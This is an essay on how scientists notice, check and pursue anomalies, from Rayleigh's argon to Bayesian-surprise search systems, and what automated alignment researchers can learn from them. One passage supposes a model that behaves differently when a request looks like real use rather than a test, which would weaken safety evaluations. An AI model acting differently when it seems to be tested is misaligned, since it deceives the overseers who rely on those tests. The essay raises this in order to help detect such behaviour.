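# How Scientists Notice and Pursue Anomalies, and What Automated Alignment Researchers Can Take from It

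## What an anomaly is and how its handling is studied

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what a researcher's theory or experience led them to expect. Some anomalies have opened new fields, but many more have come from a dirty flask or an arithmetic mistake, and researchers seldom know at the start which kind they have. Historians, sociologists and psychologists have long studied how scientists handle anomalies, and their findings now matter to people who build AI systems that do research.

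In the middle of the twentieth century, two medical researchers, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, each injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from papaya, and saw the animals' ears flop over. As Bashyam (2007) recounts in *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears*, Thomas suspected that protein-cutting enzymes cause the tissue damage of rheumatic fever, and he expected papain to produce similar lesions. It produced none, but the ears drooped within hours, and when Thomas examined them he found that much of the cartilage matrix had gone. After three or four days the cartilage came back and the ears stood up, and a second injection made them droop again. He published in 1956, then showed that vitamin A has the same effect, and this work eventually led to the discovery of the enzymes that break down tissue in rheumatoid arthritis.

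Kellner had been curious about the ears too. The sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox reconstructed the episode in 1958, and Copeland (2017) retells their account in *On Serendipity in Science*. In that account, the two men's original observations were essentially the same, but Kellner turned to other research. Barber and Fox describe ordinary obstacles, such as running out of rabbits, fixed ideas about what cartilage is like, lack of time and a more attractive project.

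The ears were an anomaly because papain was not supposed to make them wilt. They might also have been an artifact, an effect produced by the instrument, the code or the procedure rather than by the thing under study. For example, a contaminated batch of enzyme could have wilted them. A result that conflicts with expectation is an anomaly whatever its cause, so the researcher has to find out whether it is also an artifact. "Anomaly" is a more useful term than "serendipity", the usual word for stories like this one. Copeland argues that "serendipity" applies only in hindsight, once the outcome has proved valuable. A researcher can call something an anomaly as soon as it turns up, although scientists see some facts as anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, which Alan Lightman and Owen Gingerich call retrorecognition.

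Handling an anomaly can be divided into six steps: expect, notice, check, choose, pose, persist. Thomas expected lesions but noticed a change in the ears. He checked it by repeating the injection. He chose to spend time on a side effect that newspapers found funny, posed the question of what destroys the cartilage, and persisted through several years of further experiments. In practice, researchers return to earlier steps, and a failed check can lead them to form a new expectation. Kellner also completed the first two steps, but he stopped at a later one.

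### Kuhn's account

The best-known theory of how anomalies affect a science comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn starts from normal science, which he defines in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* as research based firmly on past achievements that a community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its work. He calls the shared framework a paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools for solving them.

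Normal research builds expectations into its procedures as well as into researchers' minds. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* (1962), Kuhn describes the standard eighteenth-century test for the "goodness" of air. A chemist mixed two volumes of the sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured the gas left over. Ordinary air left one volume. At these fixed proportions oxygen also left close to one volume, so when Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested it, both identified it as ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained.

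An anomaly violates an expectation. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed that a chemically coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus glowed whenever the current ran. He hardly left the laboratory for seven weeks, and by the end of December he had discovered X-rays. At least one other investigator had already seen the glow without discovering anything. Kuhn explains this by arguing that anomalies are hard to notice, and he supports the claim with an experiment that Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published in 1949. They showed playing cards to people for brief, gradually lengthening exposures and included impossible cards, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures people almost always named the false cards as normal ones, without hesitation. With longer exposures they grew uneasy, and most suddenly saw what was wrong. Some never did.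 Even at forty times the exposure needed to recognize ordinary cards, people failed to recognize more than a tenth of the false ones. Naming cards is very different from laboratory work, and Kuhn leaves open whether the experiment is more than a metaphor.

Most anomalies do not lead to major changes in theory. In his chapter *The Response to Crisis* (1962), Kuhn describes how, for sixty years after Newton, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point where its orbit comes nearest the earth) was half the observed figure. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but almost nobody took them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law had been applied with faulty mathematics and did not need to change. Physicists also knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit, and they set the problem aside. General relativity eventually explained it, after a crisis that the problem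 with Mercury's orbit had not helped cause. Kuhn concludes that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom get significant work done.

A few anomalies grow into a crisis, in which specialists lose confidence in the framework and start to produce rival versions of it. Kuhn doubts that any general rule identifies these anomalies, but his cases suggest some of what matters. The anomaly may touch a fundamental principle, or block something people need, as errors in astronomy blocked calendar reform. It may become pressing when techniques improve. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, for example, but this began to trouble them seriously only once they could capture and weigh gases. Or the anomaly may have gone unsolved for a very long time. A crisis ends in one of three ways. Normal research solves the problem, the field sets it aside for a later generation,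 or a new framework appears and scientists fight over whether to accept it. Kuhn says scientists never abandon a framework merely because facts contradict it; they also need another to replace it. He gives no rule for how long to wait. Imre Lakatos later tried to fill this gap with a test of whether a research program still predicts anything new.

It is unclear how far to trust Kuhn's account, because he selected the episodes he argues from. They come mostly from physics, chemistry and astronomy, and lean heavily toward famous discoveries. He also admits that his method has limits, writing that it is a question for the psychologist even more than for the historian how scientists proceed when they know only that something has gone badly wrong.

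### Three kinds of evidence

Historical case studies, including Kuhn's, can follow an anomaly for decades and show how one step led to the next. Careful ones also correct popular accounts, such as the story that penicillin began in 1928 with a stray mould on Alexander Fleming's culture plate. *The Structure of Serendipity* (de Rond and Thietart, 2005) lists at least seven scientists, among them Louis Pasteur, who had established decades earlier that moulds can stop bacteria from growing. In 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, described a penicillin-based treatment that he had tried successfully on animals.

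Much of the case literature is less careful. De Rond and Thietart repeat the complaint that research on serendipity consists largely of anecdotes, some of them close to hero worship. For *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) spent six months in the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton and built a database of 118 examples. Merton had acknowledged that many of his stories were understated, exaggerated or apocryphal, and had left himself notes to check them, but most of the checks never produced an answer. This did little harm to Yaqub's project, because sorting discoveries into types requires only plausible examples, but such examples can't support an estimate of how often anything happens. A single case also does little to confirm a theory. In *Revisiting the floppy-eared-rabbit serendipity circumstance*, Nguyen and Khuc (2022) offer the story of Thomas and Kellner as validation for a new theory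 of serendipity, but the story was already well known, so its fit mostly shows that the theory can accommodate it.

Direct observation avoids the distortions of memory. Psychologists and sociologists sit in on laboratory meetings, or record scientists talking aloud as they analyze data, and note what happens when a result comes out wrong. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn explain why this is needed. Philosophers say that anomalies are crucial to science, and scientists agree when asked, but neither shows what scientists do with the anomalies they get. Observers also catch anomalies that people explain away in half a minute and never mention again, which historians won't find in an archive. The drawbacks are a small sample and a short period of observation. After a few weeks in a laboratory, an observer can say that a group dropped an odd result but usually can't say whether it was right to do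 so.

Statistical studies of careers and papers lack that detail, but they can cover thousands of publications and compare the average outcomes of people who took risks with those of people who did not. However, they can only measure what leaves a record, such as publications, citations and prizes, and their results depend on how the investigator decides what to count. The counts of accidental discovery that de Rond and Thietart collect show how much this matters. Nearly one in ten of the most-cited scientific papers explicitly mentions serendipity. In a survey from the 1930s, 75 of 259 inventors (29%) said that chance had played some part in their inventing. A study of 43 cosmic phenomena found that about half were discovered by serendipity. The counts come from different fields, but some of the variation is surely due to how the information was gathered, since the inventors were asked about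 chance, while papers were counted only if they mentioned serendipity unprompted.

All three counts include only discoveries and inventions that somebody made, so they are open to survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that succeeded. Suppose 1,000 scientists reject the consensus in their fields and refuse to give up, and only the 10 who are right get biographies. Anyone who reads all ten books will find that the stubborn dissenter was right every time, although the true rate was 1 in 100. Even the true rate doesn't show that persistence is a good sign. If another 9,000 dissenters gave up, and 90 of them were right but got no biographies, then the people who quit were right as often as the people who persisted.

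The rabbits are a rare, partial exception. As Copeland notes, hardly anyone publishes an account of a discovery that was never made, and historians know about missed discoveries because someone else later made them. We know about Kellner's rabbits because Thomas later made the discovery with his own. Even so, Kellner is easily left out of the story. Bashyam's article, which appeared in the journal that had published Thomas's paper, does not mention him.

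### Research agents and alignment research

A research agent is an AI model that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human help. The model works inside a scaffold, which is the software, prompts and tools that let it run code, read files and keep notes. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. An automated alignment researcher is a research agent assigned to alignment research.

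The main argument for building automated alignment researchers, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that human researchers without help from AI will not solve the problems of alignment quickly enough to keep pace with the systems companies are building. Much of the daily work, such as writing and debugging code, managing computing resources and preparing data, also resembles other machine-learning engineering, where agents are already useful. Critics reply that this hands the most important science there is to systems whose reliability is itself in question. Both positions can be true, and together they are a reason to study closely how such agents handle unexpected results.

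Safety tests mostly check for failures that somebody has already imagined. A failure that nobody imagined has no test, so its first trace may well be an odd result in an experiment about something else. Suppose an agent is measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and the logs show that the model writes much longer answers whenever a request mentions a realistic file name. This may be an artifact of a bug in the logging code, which the agent should fix before moving on. Or the model may behave differently when a request looks like real use rather than a test. In that case, the refusal rate that the agent was about to report is weak evidence of how the model will behave once people are using it. The agent would still have followed its instructions if it reported only the refusal rate. A standard safety test, like the chemists' test for air, has fixed settings, and a dangerous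 model could look ordinary at those settings.

Agents do have one advantage over human scientists as objects of study. Their developers can log every run, including the leads an agent dropped. They can also rerun the same experiment with a known anomaly planted in it, whereas researchers could not have Kellner repeat his rabbit experiments.

### Whether alignment research has a paradigm

If anomalies show up only against expectations, it matters how definite alignment researchers' expectations are, and they disagree about this. Many call the field pre-paradigmatic, which Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* defines as having no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail, which works on agent foundations (the theory of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them), adds that people in the field do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. It therefore describes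 many of its own research problems as a search for definitions. Alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further, describing experts in the field as sharing a fundamental confusion. In a subject like computational complexity theory, by contrast, a trained reader knows the handful of forms a result can take and can place a new one immediately.

Others think the label is out of date, at least for parts of the field. Lee Sharkey has argued that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs internally, is no longer pre-paradigmatic. Some say much the same of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly. Still others would drop the vocabulary altogether, arguing that Kuhn's scheme has little clear support beyond his own case studies and that people often mean different things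 by "pre-paradigmatic". One proposed test is to train AI researchers on the field's existing output and see how well they do. A bad result would be hard to interpret, since either weak models or poor data could cause it.

The complaint about Kuhn's evidence is fair, but his point that more precise expectations make smaller departures noticeable does not depend on the rest of his scheme. An interpretability researcher who predicts that switching off one component will halve a model's accuracy on a task can be surprised by a drop of a tenth, while one who expects only that the component matters cannot. When expectations are that loose, an agent told to report anything surprising will report either very little or nearly everything, and two experts reading its list may disagree about which items are odd.

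Definite expectations can also come from a theory that only part of a field accepts. Kuhn's example is the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Electrical research at the time had competing schools but no single paradigm. One school held that electricity is a fluid, so some of its members tried to bottle it. They held a water-filled glass vial in one hand while a generator charged the water, and got a severe shock when they touched the water with the other hand. They were wrong to think the jar stored the fluid, but their theory was definite enough that they knew what to build. The experiments that followed, many of them Benjamin Franklin's, forced a drastic revision of the theory and gave electricity its first full paradigm.

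## Forming expectations precise enough to be violated

The inventors of the Leyden jar got a definite expectation from a theory. Scientists can also form one by repeating a measurement until the results agree closely, which is how the discovery of argon began.

### The weight of nitrogen

In the early 1890s the English physicist Lord Rayleigh was measuring the densities of common gases by weighing them in a glass globe. To get nitrogen, he bubbled air through liquid ammonia and passed it through a red-hot tube, where hydrogen from the ammonia combined with the oxygen in the air. Rayleigh recalled in *Argon* (1895), a public lecture, that he thought the work was complete after a few results agreed. But he believed in using more than one method, so he also tried removing the oxygen with red-hot copper, as earlier workers had, and fully expected the same value. The nitrogen he made with copper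 was heavier by one part in a thousand.

A thousandth of the gas in the globe weighed about 2.3 milligrams. Rayleigh could take so small a difference seriously because his repeat weighings differed by much less. Seven weighings of nitrogen from air that he made in the winter of 1893–94, using two methods of removing the oxygen, all fall within 0.42 milligrams of one another. If they had scattered over five milligrams, he would have had no reason to think that the two kinds of nitrogen differed. In *Density of Nitrogen* (1892), a letter to *Nature* asking chemists for help, Rayleigh called the difference "entirely outside the errors of experiment". He had already tested two explanations. Leftover oxygen would have made the copper nitrogen too heavy, but explaining the difference would have required about 1% oxygen, and a chemical test found none. Traces of hydrogen would have made the ammonia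 nitrogen too light, so he added hydrogen to the other gas. The apparatus removed it, and the density did not change.

He then tried to make the discrepancy bigger, reasoning that a larger effect would be easier to explain. Only about a seventh of the nitrogen in the ammonia method came from the ammonia, and the rest came from the air. When he used pure oxygen in place of air, all the nitrogen came from the ammonia, and the gap grew about fivefold, to half a percent. Nitrogen from other chemicals was light as well. These are the weights that Rayleigh showed his audience, all for the same globe under the same conditions:

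| Source of the nitrogen | Weight (grams) |
|---|---|
| Air, oxygen removed by hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, by hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, by ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| **Mean for air** | **2.3102** |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Urea | 2.2985 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
| **Mean for chemicals** | **2.2990** |

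The gap of 11 milligrams is more than 25 times the range of the seven weighings of nitrogen from air. The chemical nitrogen varied more: four weighings of nitrogen from nitric oxide spread over 3.7 milligrams, which is more than the discrepancy that started the inquiry. If Rayleigh's first two methods had both been that uneven, he might well have missed the discrepancy.

Rayleigh still did not know which of the two gases was the odd one. He first suspected that some molecules in the lighter gas had split into single atoms. Such atoms ought to recombine, so he stored the gas for eight months and weighed it again, but its density had not changed. The other possibility was that nitrogen from air contained something heavier. A colleague, James Dewar, referred him to a paper by Henry Cavendish, who a century earlier had passed electric sparks through air and oxygen so that the nitrogen combined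 with the oxygen and could be absorbed. A small bubble, about 1/120 of the nitrogen, would not combine. Rayleigh repeated the experiment with a stronger discharge and, according to APS's *Lord Rayleigh and the Discovery of Argon*, collected about a cubic centimeter of a gas that showed no trace of nitrogen's spectrum. The chemist William Ramsay isolated the same gas by passing atmospheric nitrogen over red-hot magnesium, which absorbs nitrogen. They named it argon. It is about 40% denser than nitrogen, so a little over 1% of it accounts for the extra half percent in weight.

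These cases support Kuhn's claim that precise expectations expose small departures. Cavendish had argon in his tube but no reason to see it as an anomaly, because he didn't know how small the residue ought to be. He took 1/120 as an upper limit on any second gas and investigated no further. Rayleigh had an anomaly before he isolated any argon, because two of his measurements should have matched and didn't.

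Rayleigh's expectation was modest. Chemistry implied that nitrogen should have the same density however it was prepared, and he weighed the gas precisely enough to see that expectation fail. He still needed a second method of preparation to find the discrepancy. Leduc had used copper and obtained nearly the same density as Rayleigh, but their agreement didn't reveal the problem because both were weighing the same mixture of nitrogen and argon. Chemical theory had helped to expose argon, but it then made the gas harder to accept. As Le Moyne College's *Expanding the Periodic System* explains, the periodic table of 1895 seemed to have no room for an element of argon's atomic weight until Ramsay proposed a solution and found more gases of the same family.

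### When expectation changes what people see

A strong expectation can also hide a departure from it, as it did in the playing-card experiment that Kuhn relied on. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed five cards each to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Between one and four of the five were trick cards, printed in the wrong color for their suit. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times at each of a series of longer exposures up to one second. After each exposure, the students reported what they thought they saw. Bruner and Postman counted a card as recognized after two correct reports in a row. On average, students needed an exposure of 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognize a trick card.

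The students' answers in the meantime are more informative than the averages. All but one at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, calling a red six of spades, for example, an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. Half saw a compromise color on the red trick cards, such as purple, "rusty black" or black in red light. Sixteen became confused, and one of them said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Six complained that the symbols pointed the wrong way, which they did for the suit these students thought they were seeing. Four of the six went on to identify the card. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

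Students recognized trick cards much faster once they had seen others. They took 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card that came first in the session, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards brought no improvement, which suggests that the students were learning that trick cards existed. However, the design did not separate the effect of the cards' order from that of their difficulty, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

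Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, but the evidence for this is weaker than the study's fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their view that the findings are inconsistent with resistance. People may instead take longer to report a red spade because they have handled thousands of cards without seeing one, and so have good reason to want a longer look.

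On either explanation, the students' expectations affected what they reported. Rayleigh was less exposed to this because he could record a weight before comparing it with the expected one. A research agent can work the same way if it writes down a predicted number and a margin before an experiment and has ordinary code check the result. An agent that only reads a log and summarizes it is more like the students, since it may describe an odd result as the usual one.

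### Anomalies that become visible only once explained

Better measurement does not help with every anomaly. Lightman and Gingerich argue in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (*Science*, 1992) that scientists recognize some facts as anomalies only after a new theory explains them, which they call retrorecognition. Until then, they argue, scientists ignore these facts or accept them as simply how the world is.

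Their most striking example is the flatness problem in cosmology. In the Big Bang model, gravity slows the expansion of the universe. Cosmologists write Ω for the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to the kinetic energy of its expansion. The universe will eventually collapse if Ω is greater than 1 and will expand forever if it is less than 1. A "flat" universe has an Ω of exactly 1. In 1992, measurements put Ω at about 0.1, and cosmologists felt certain that it was between 0.1 and 10.

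For Ω to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10 today, the universe's kinetic and gravitational energies had to match to within one part in 10⁵⁹ at the start, according to Lightman and Gingerich. A simplified calculation with Newton's physics shows why the match had to be so close. The difference between the two energies stays constant while each of them shrinks as the expansion slows, so an imbalance that was negligible at first becomes large relative to both. If the kinetic energy shrinks by a factor of 10⁵⁹, a starting imbalance of one part in 10⁵⁹ ends up as large as the kinetic energy that remains.

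Robert Dicke of Princeton pointed this out in 1969, but for years few cosmologists thought it needed an explanation. The Big Bang model allowed any starting value, so no value could contradict it. Margaret Geller compared the problem to a religious argument and asked how anyone could talk about the prior probability of the starting value when there is only one universe. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion that would have driven Ω close to 1 from almost any starting value. Guth still included an appendix arguing that the problem was real. Many cosmologists then changed their minds. One of them, Charles Misner, said he had not taken the problem seriously earlier because he couldn't see what to do with the equations. Not everyone accepted inflation or the problem, as Lightman and Gingerich acknowledge. Later measurements, which also count dark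 energy, have put the universe within about 1% of flat.

The fit of the continents took longer to be recognized as an anomaly. By the early seventeenth century, anyone with a good map of the Atlantic could have noticed that South America and Africa look like adjoining puzzle pieces. Around 1800 Alexander von Humboldt proposed that the lands around the Atlantic had once been joined. Half a century later Antonio Snider-Pellegrini argued the same, adding fossil evidence and a preposterous mechanism, and Osmond Fisher suggested another mechanism in 1881. Most geologists paid no attention, because they believed that land could move only up and down. Alfred Wegener made a much more careful case from rocks and fossils in 1912, but it remained controversial until the mid-1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean floor became convincing. Plate tectonics then supplied a believable mechanism, and the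 fit, which most geologists had regarded as a curiosity, became a famous failure of the old theory.

Wegener and Dicke each saw an anomaly before there was an accepted explanation, though their wider fields recognized it late. The motion of Mars is a clearer example of an anomaly that was recognized only after it had been explained. Mars moves backward against the stars, and is at its brightest, when it is opposite the sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centered system could reproduce this only if he set the timing to fit, and for some 1,400 years nobody remarked that this was odd. Gemma Frisius did so in the generation after Copernicus, whose sun-centered system made the coincidence unavoidable. Lightman and Gingerich chose their five examples to illustrate this pattern, which they call retrorecognition, and they concede that it is hard to document because people seldom write about what does not strike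 them. Their examples therefore establish that retrorecognition happens, but not how common it is.

Their examples also show that precise expectations can't expose every anomaly, because a theory can permit a coincidence without explaining it. Argon contradicted an expectation, but the timing of Mars agreed with Ptolemy's system and the flatness of the universe was compatible with the Big Bang model, so more accurate measurements of either would not have revealed a conflict. Another such coincidence is that different materials fall with the same acceleration, which Loránd Eötvös showed to within a few parts in a billion in the late nineteenth century. Physicists went on treating this as a given until Einstein built general relativity around it.

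A plan to collect anomalies first and theorize later would therefore work for argon but fail for flatness, because before 1969 nobody would have listed flatness as an anomaly. It would be better to record ordinary facts too, especially settings that someone had to choose by hand and quantities that agree for no known reason, and to review the record whenever a new theory appears. This is tedious for people but takes agents fairly little effort. Suppose several language models from different companies all begin to refuse a certain kind of request at about the same length of conversation. A team with no theory of refusals might log this and move on, but an agent that later tested a theory about long conversations could find it in the log. Most such coincidences will still mean nothing, so an agent should use the new theory to make at least one prediction that nobody has yet checked.

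### Measuring surprise

An agent that looks for violated expectations needs some measure of how badly a result violates them. One candidate is Bayesian surprise, the distance between what an observer believed before seeing the data and what the observer believes afterwards. For a claim that is either true or false, let *p* be the probability before and *q* the probability after. The usual measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

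*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

If belief in a claim falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the two terms are −0.43 and 2.40, which sum to about 1.97 bits of surprise. If belief rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the surprise is about 0.02 bits. An observer who starts undecided at 0.5 and ends at 0.2 scores 0.28 bits, because they had a weaker expectation to violate.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a dataset for results that surprise a language model, without starting from a research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the results to propose more hypotheses. To measure belief, the system queries the model repeatedly (30 times in the main experiments) about whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result, and then combines the two sets of answers. A result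 counts as surprising only if it moves the average belief to or across 0.5. The search favors lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, but also tests some that it has hardly tried.

The crossing rule is strict enough to miss a large change in the model's answers. If the model answers "true" 27 times out of 30 before the test and 6 times out of 30 after it, the combined belief under the original formula falls only to about 0.55, so the system records no surprise. But combining the answers ensures that the earlier belief still counts. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a model 25 facts for and 25 against the claim that health predicts lifespan, its belief fell from 0.96 to 0.51, as if it had held no view beforehand. Calculating the combined belief explicitly gave 0.74. Language models may abandon an expectation as soon as they see any evidence, which is another reason to record the expectation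 first.

On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per run, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than other search methods did, and it ranked first on 17 of the datasets. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people to rate hypotheses, and the raters found 67% of those from the Bayesian search surprising, compared with 11% from a search that asked the model directly whether it was surprised. The raters, whom Agarwal and colleagues call domain experts, had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field and were recruited through an online platform. Some had little familiarity with the subject, and they typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising the model is "only a proxy" for novelty to humans.

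In February 2026 they replaced the divergence with the simple change in average belief, which is easier to interpret but gives no extra weight to overturning a near-certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.50 now counts the same as a fall from 0.75 to 0.26, although by the formula above the first is worth 2.33 bits and the second 0.76.

A more serious fault was that AutoDiscovery compared each result with the model's initial expectations and ignored everything the search had found since, so it could count much the same finding as a surprise again and again. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) had the system consult the 25 most similar earlier results before stating its expectation. More than half of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, for a net drop of about 37%. Human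 experts found a similar problem on a smaller scale. They judged that earlier results would have informed their expectations for 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding the search for finding the corrected kind of surprise made no consistent difference, but changing which hypotheses the system tested did help. The revised search discards near-duplicates and hypotheses that earlier results already provide a lot of evidence about, and it favors those least like anything tested so far. It produced about 31% more of the corrected surprises than the original search, but only 13% more than the original search with duplicates removed, so much of the benefit came from avoiding repeated tests.

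A result that surprises a model may not surprise specialists in the field. The model may lack knowledge that every specialist has, and its reports will then include results the field already knows. It may also expect a result that astonished specialists, because it has read the paper that reported it. The comparison is harder in alignment research, where specialists disagree about what to expect. An agent's surprises are more useful if it also searches the literature and records whether a result violates its own expectation, a named researcher's, or that of a published theory.

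Chance results are another hazard. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) recall the "noisy TV problem" from earlier research on artificial curiosity, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees can become fixated on noise, because noise never becomes predictable. Researchers responded by rewarding improvement in prediction. Bayesian surprise should avoid the problem in principle, since an observer learns nothing new about static by watching it. But AutoDiscovery judges a hypothesis from a test on one dataset, where a fluke can shift belief as far as a real effect, and a search that keeps the most surprising of 500 results will tend to keep flukes. Amayuelas and colleagues say a curious agent would hold several rival hypotheses, work out what each predicts for every available experiment, run the experiment it expects to learn most from,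 and use what it learned in later work. They argue that current agents mostly try different things without improving a model of what they are studying.

A true-or-false hypothesis also discards the precision that Rayleigh depended on. "Nitrogen from air and nitrogen from ammonia have about the same density" is true to within 1%, so an agent that tested it in those words would find it supported and would not be surprised. To notice the discrepancy, the agent would have to predict the weight in the globe to within a milligram or so. It would also need a reason to run the second method. Rayleigh ran it as a precaution, expecting to confirm a number he already had, and a search that favors hypotheses unlike any it has tested would have ranked that experiment near the bottom. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. An agent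 could guard against this by setting aside part of its budget to repeat important measurements by a different method, even when it is confident of the answer.

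## Noticing what the question did not ask about

A researcher can have precise expectations and still miss an oddity in plain view, because their question gives them no reason to look at it. Two biologists, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher, tested this by hiding an image of a gorilla in a data set.

### A gorilla in the data

*A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) describes an experiment in which students analyzed invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Some students had to test three hypotheses, such as that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then say what else they could conclude. The others only had to say what they could conclude. When plotted, steps against body mass index formed a picture of a waving gorilla. The students without hypotheses were more likely to find it (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034,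 33 students).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a third of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, their odds would have been 1 to 2. With an odds ratio of 4.8, the other group's odds would then be 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%. So Yanai and Lercher's "almost five times more likely" could mean only about twice the probability. The P value means that a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 times in 100 if the instructions made no difference. With 33 students, the result could have disappeared if a few of them had done differently.

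The two groups' instructions differed in more than the hypotheses. According to *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that reprints the instructions, Yanai and Lercher told the students without hypotheses to examine the data and asked what they noticed. They told those with hypotheses to calculate P values and then asked for further conclusions. Some of the effect may therefore come from being told to examine the data. Yanai and Lercher also compared only 33 of the 164 students who received instructions, and those 33 may not have been typical.

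Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the idea of looking without a hypothesis. They argue that even a hunch about where to look is a rudimentary hypothesis, and so is the choice of a statistical tool, just as the choice of a fishing net implies a guess about what is there to catch. They also consider a gorilla a poor stand-in for a discovery, because everyone recognizes a gorilla, whereas scientists have to work out why a new fact matters. They add that a gorilla has no more to do with health than a gorilla-shaped cloud has to do with the weather. This last objection is weak, because no real population produces a gorilla, so a student who found it had learned that the data were fake and the P values meaningless.

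In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher accept that an explorer needs to know what is normal, but they reserve the word "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test. Their example involves one of their critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. His wife, Susan Noble, and two colleagues measured an electric current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way. They had not set out to test for it, but they knew what heart currents usually look like, and their laboratory called it the "funny" current. It turned out to flow through a different class of channel, and Denis Noble and a colleague spent five years rebuilding the mathematical theory of heart rhythm around it. Felin and colleagues could call the researchers' background knowledge a hypothesis, so the example does not settle the argument, much of which is about what "hypothesis" means. Both sides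 agree that people notice things by comparing them with what they expect. The experiment tests whether a narrow task keeps people from making that comparison, and offers modest evidence that it does.

It does not show that the students looked at the gorilla without seeing it. Many of those with hypotheses never plotted the data, because the three tests did not require a plot. Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021), in *Jurassic Mark*, put the plots in front of everyone. They showed people scatterplots in quick succession, and in a few of these the green circles formed a dinosaur. One group had to judge which way the blue crosses sloped in most of the plots, while the other simply watched for anything unusual. These are the numbers who missed the dinosaur:

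| Time per plot | Judging the crosses | Watching for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 of 15 | 5 of 20 |
| 2.5 seconds | 11 of 18 | 2 of 19 |

The groups were small, and some of the people who reported the dinosaur may have been guessing. When Boger and colleagues asked about a gorilla they had never shown, 5 of the 17 watchers who reported the dinosaur at the longer exposure said they had seen the gorilla too. But the differences are large and suggest that a task can keep people from noticing a pattern they are looking straight at.

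A second look at the data, with no hypothesis to test, is an easy precaution, but it only helps if the agent actually looks. *Your AI can't see gorillas* gave the students' data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date, with the instructions that contained no hypotheses. Both models wrote code that drew the scatterplot, then reported averages and correlations and never mentioned the strange shape. When given the plot as an image, Claude concluded that the data were probably artificial, although it did not recognize a gorilla. This was one informal trial, much less thorough than later benchmarks of unprompted noticing, but it shows that a model can draw a chart without looking at it. A scaffold should therefore pass each finished chart back to the model as an image.

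### Scientists looking at their own data

Experts studying their own data seem much more attentive. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers spending 53 minutes examining images of a ring galaxy together, and a physicist spending 15 minutes checking his computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 features, including 9 anomalies, or about one anomaly every 6 minutes. The physicist remarked on 9 features, including 4 anomalies, or about one anomaly every 4 minutes. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers made an average of 7.4 further remarks about each anomaly and 1.7 about each expected feature. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2.

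The scientists kept returning to some anomalies. The astronomers found a large amount of gas in a place where no stars seemed to be forming. They agreed they couldn't ignore it, and then one of them suggested glossing over it. They moved on, but over the next 20 minutes or so they returned to the gas several times, proposed four more explanations, and considered collecting more data. The physicist said he was pretty much done, then interrupted himself to puzzle over a growth pattern he had already explained. In laboratory studies, including one by Jonathan Fugelsang and Kevin Dunbar, people have often given less weight to data that contradict a plausible theory.

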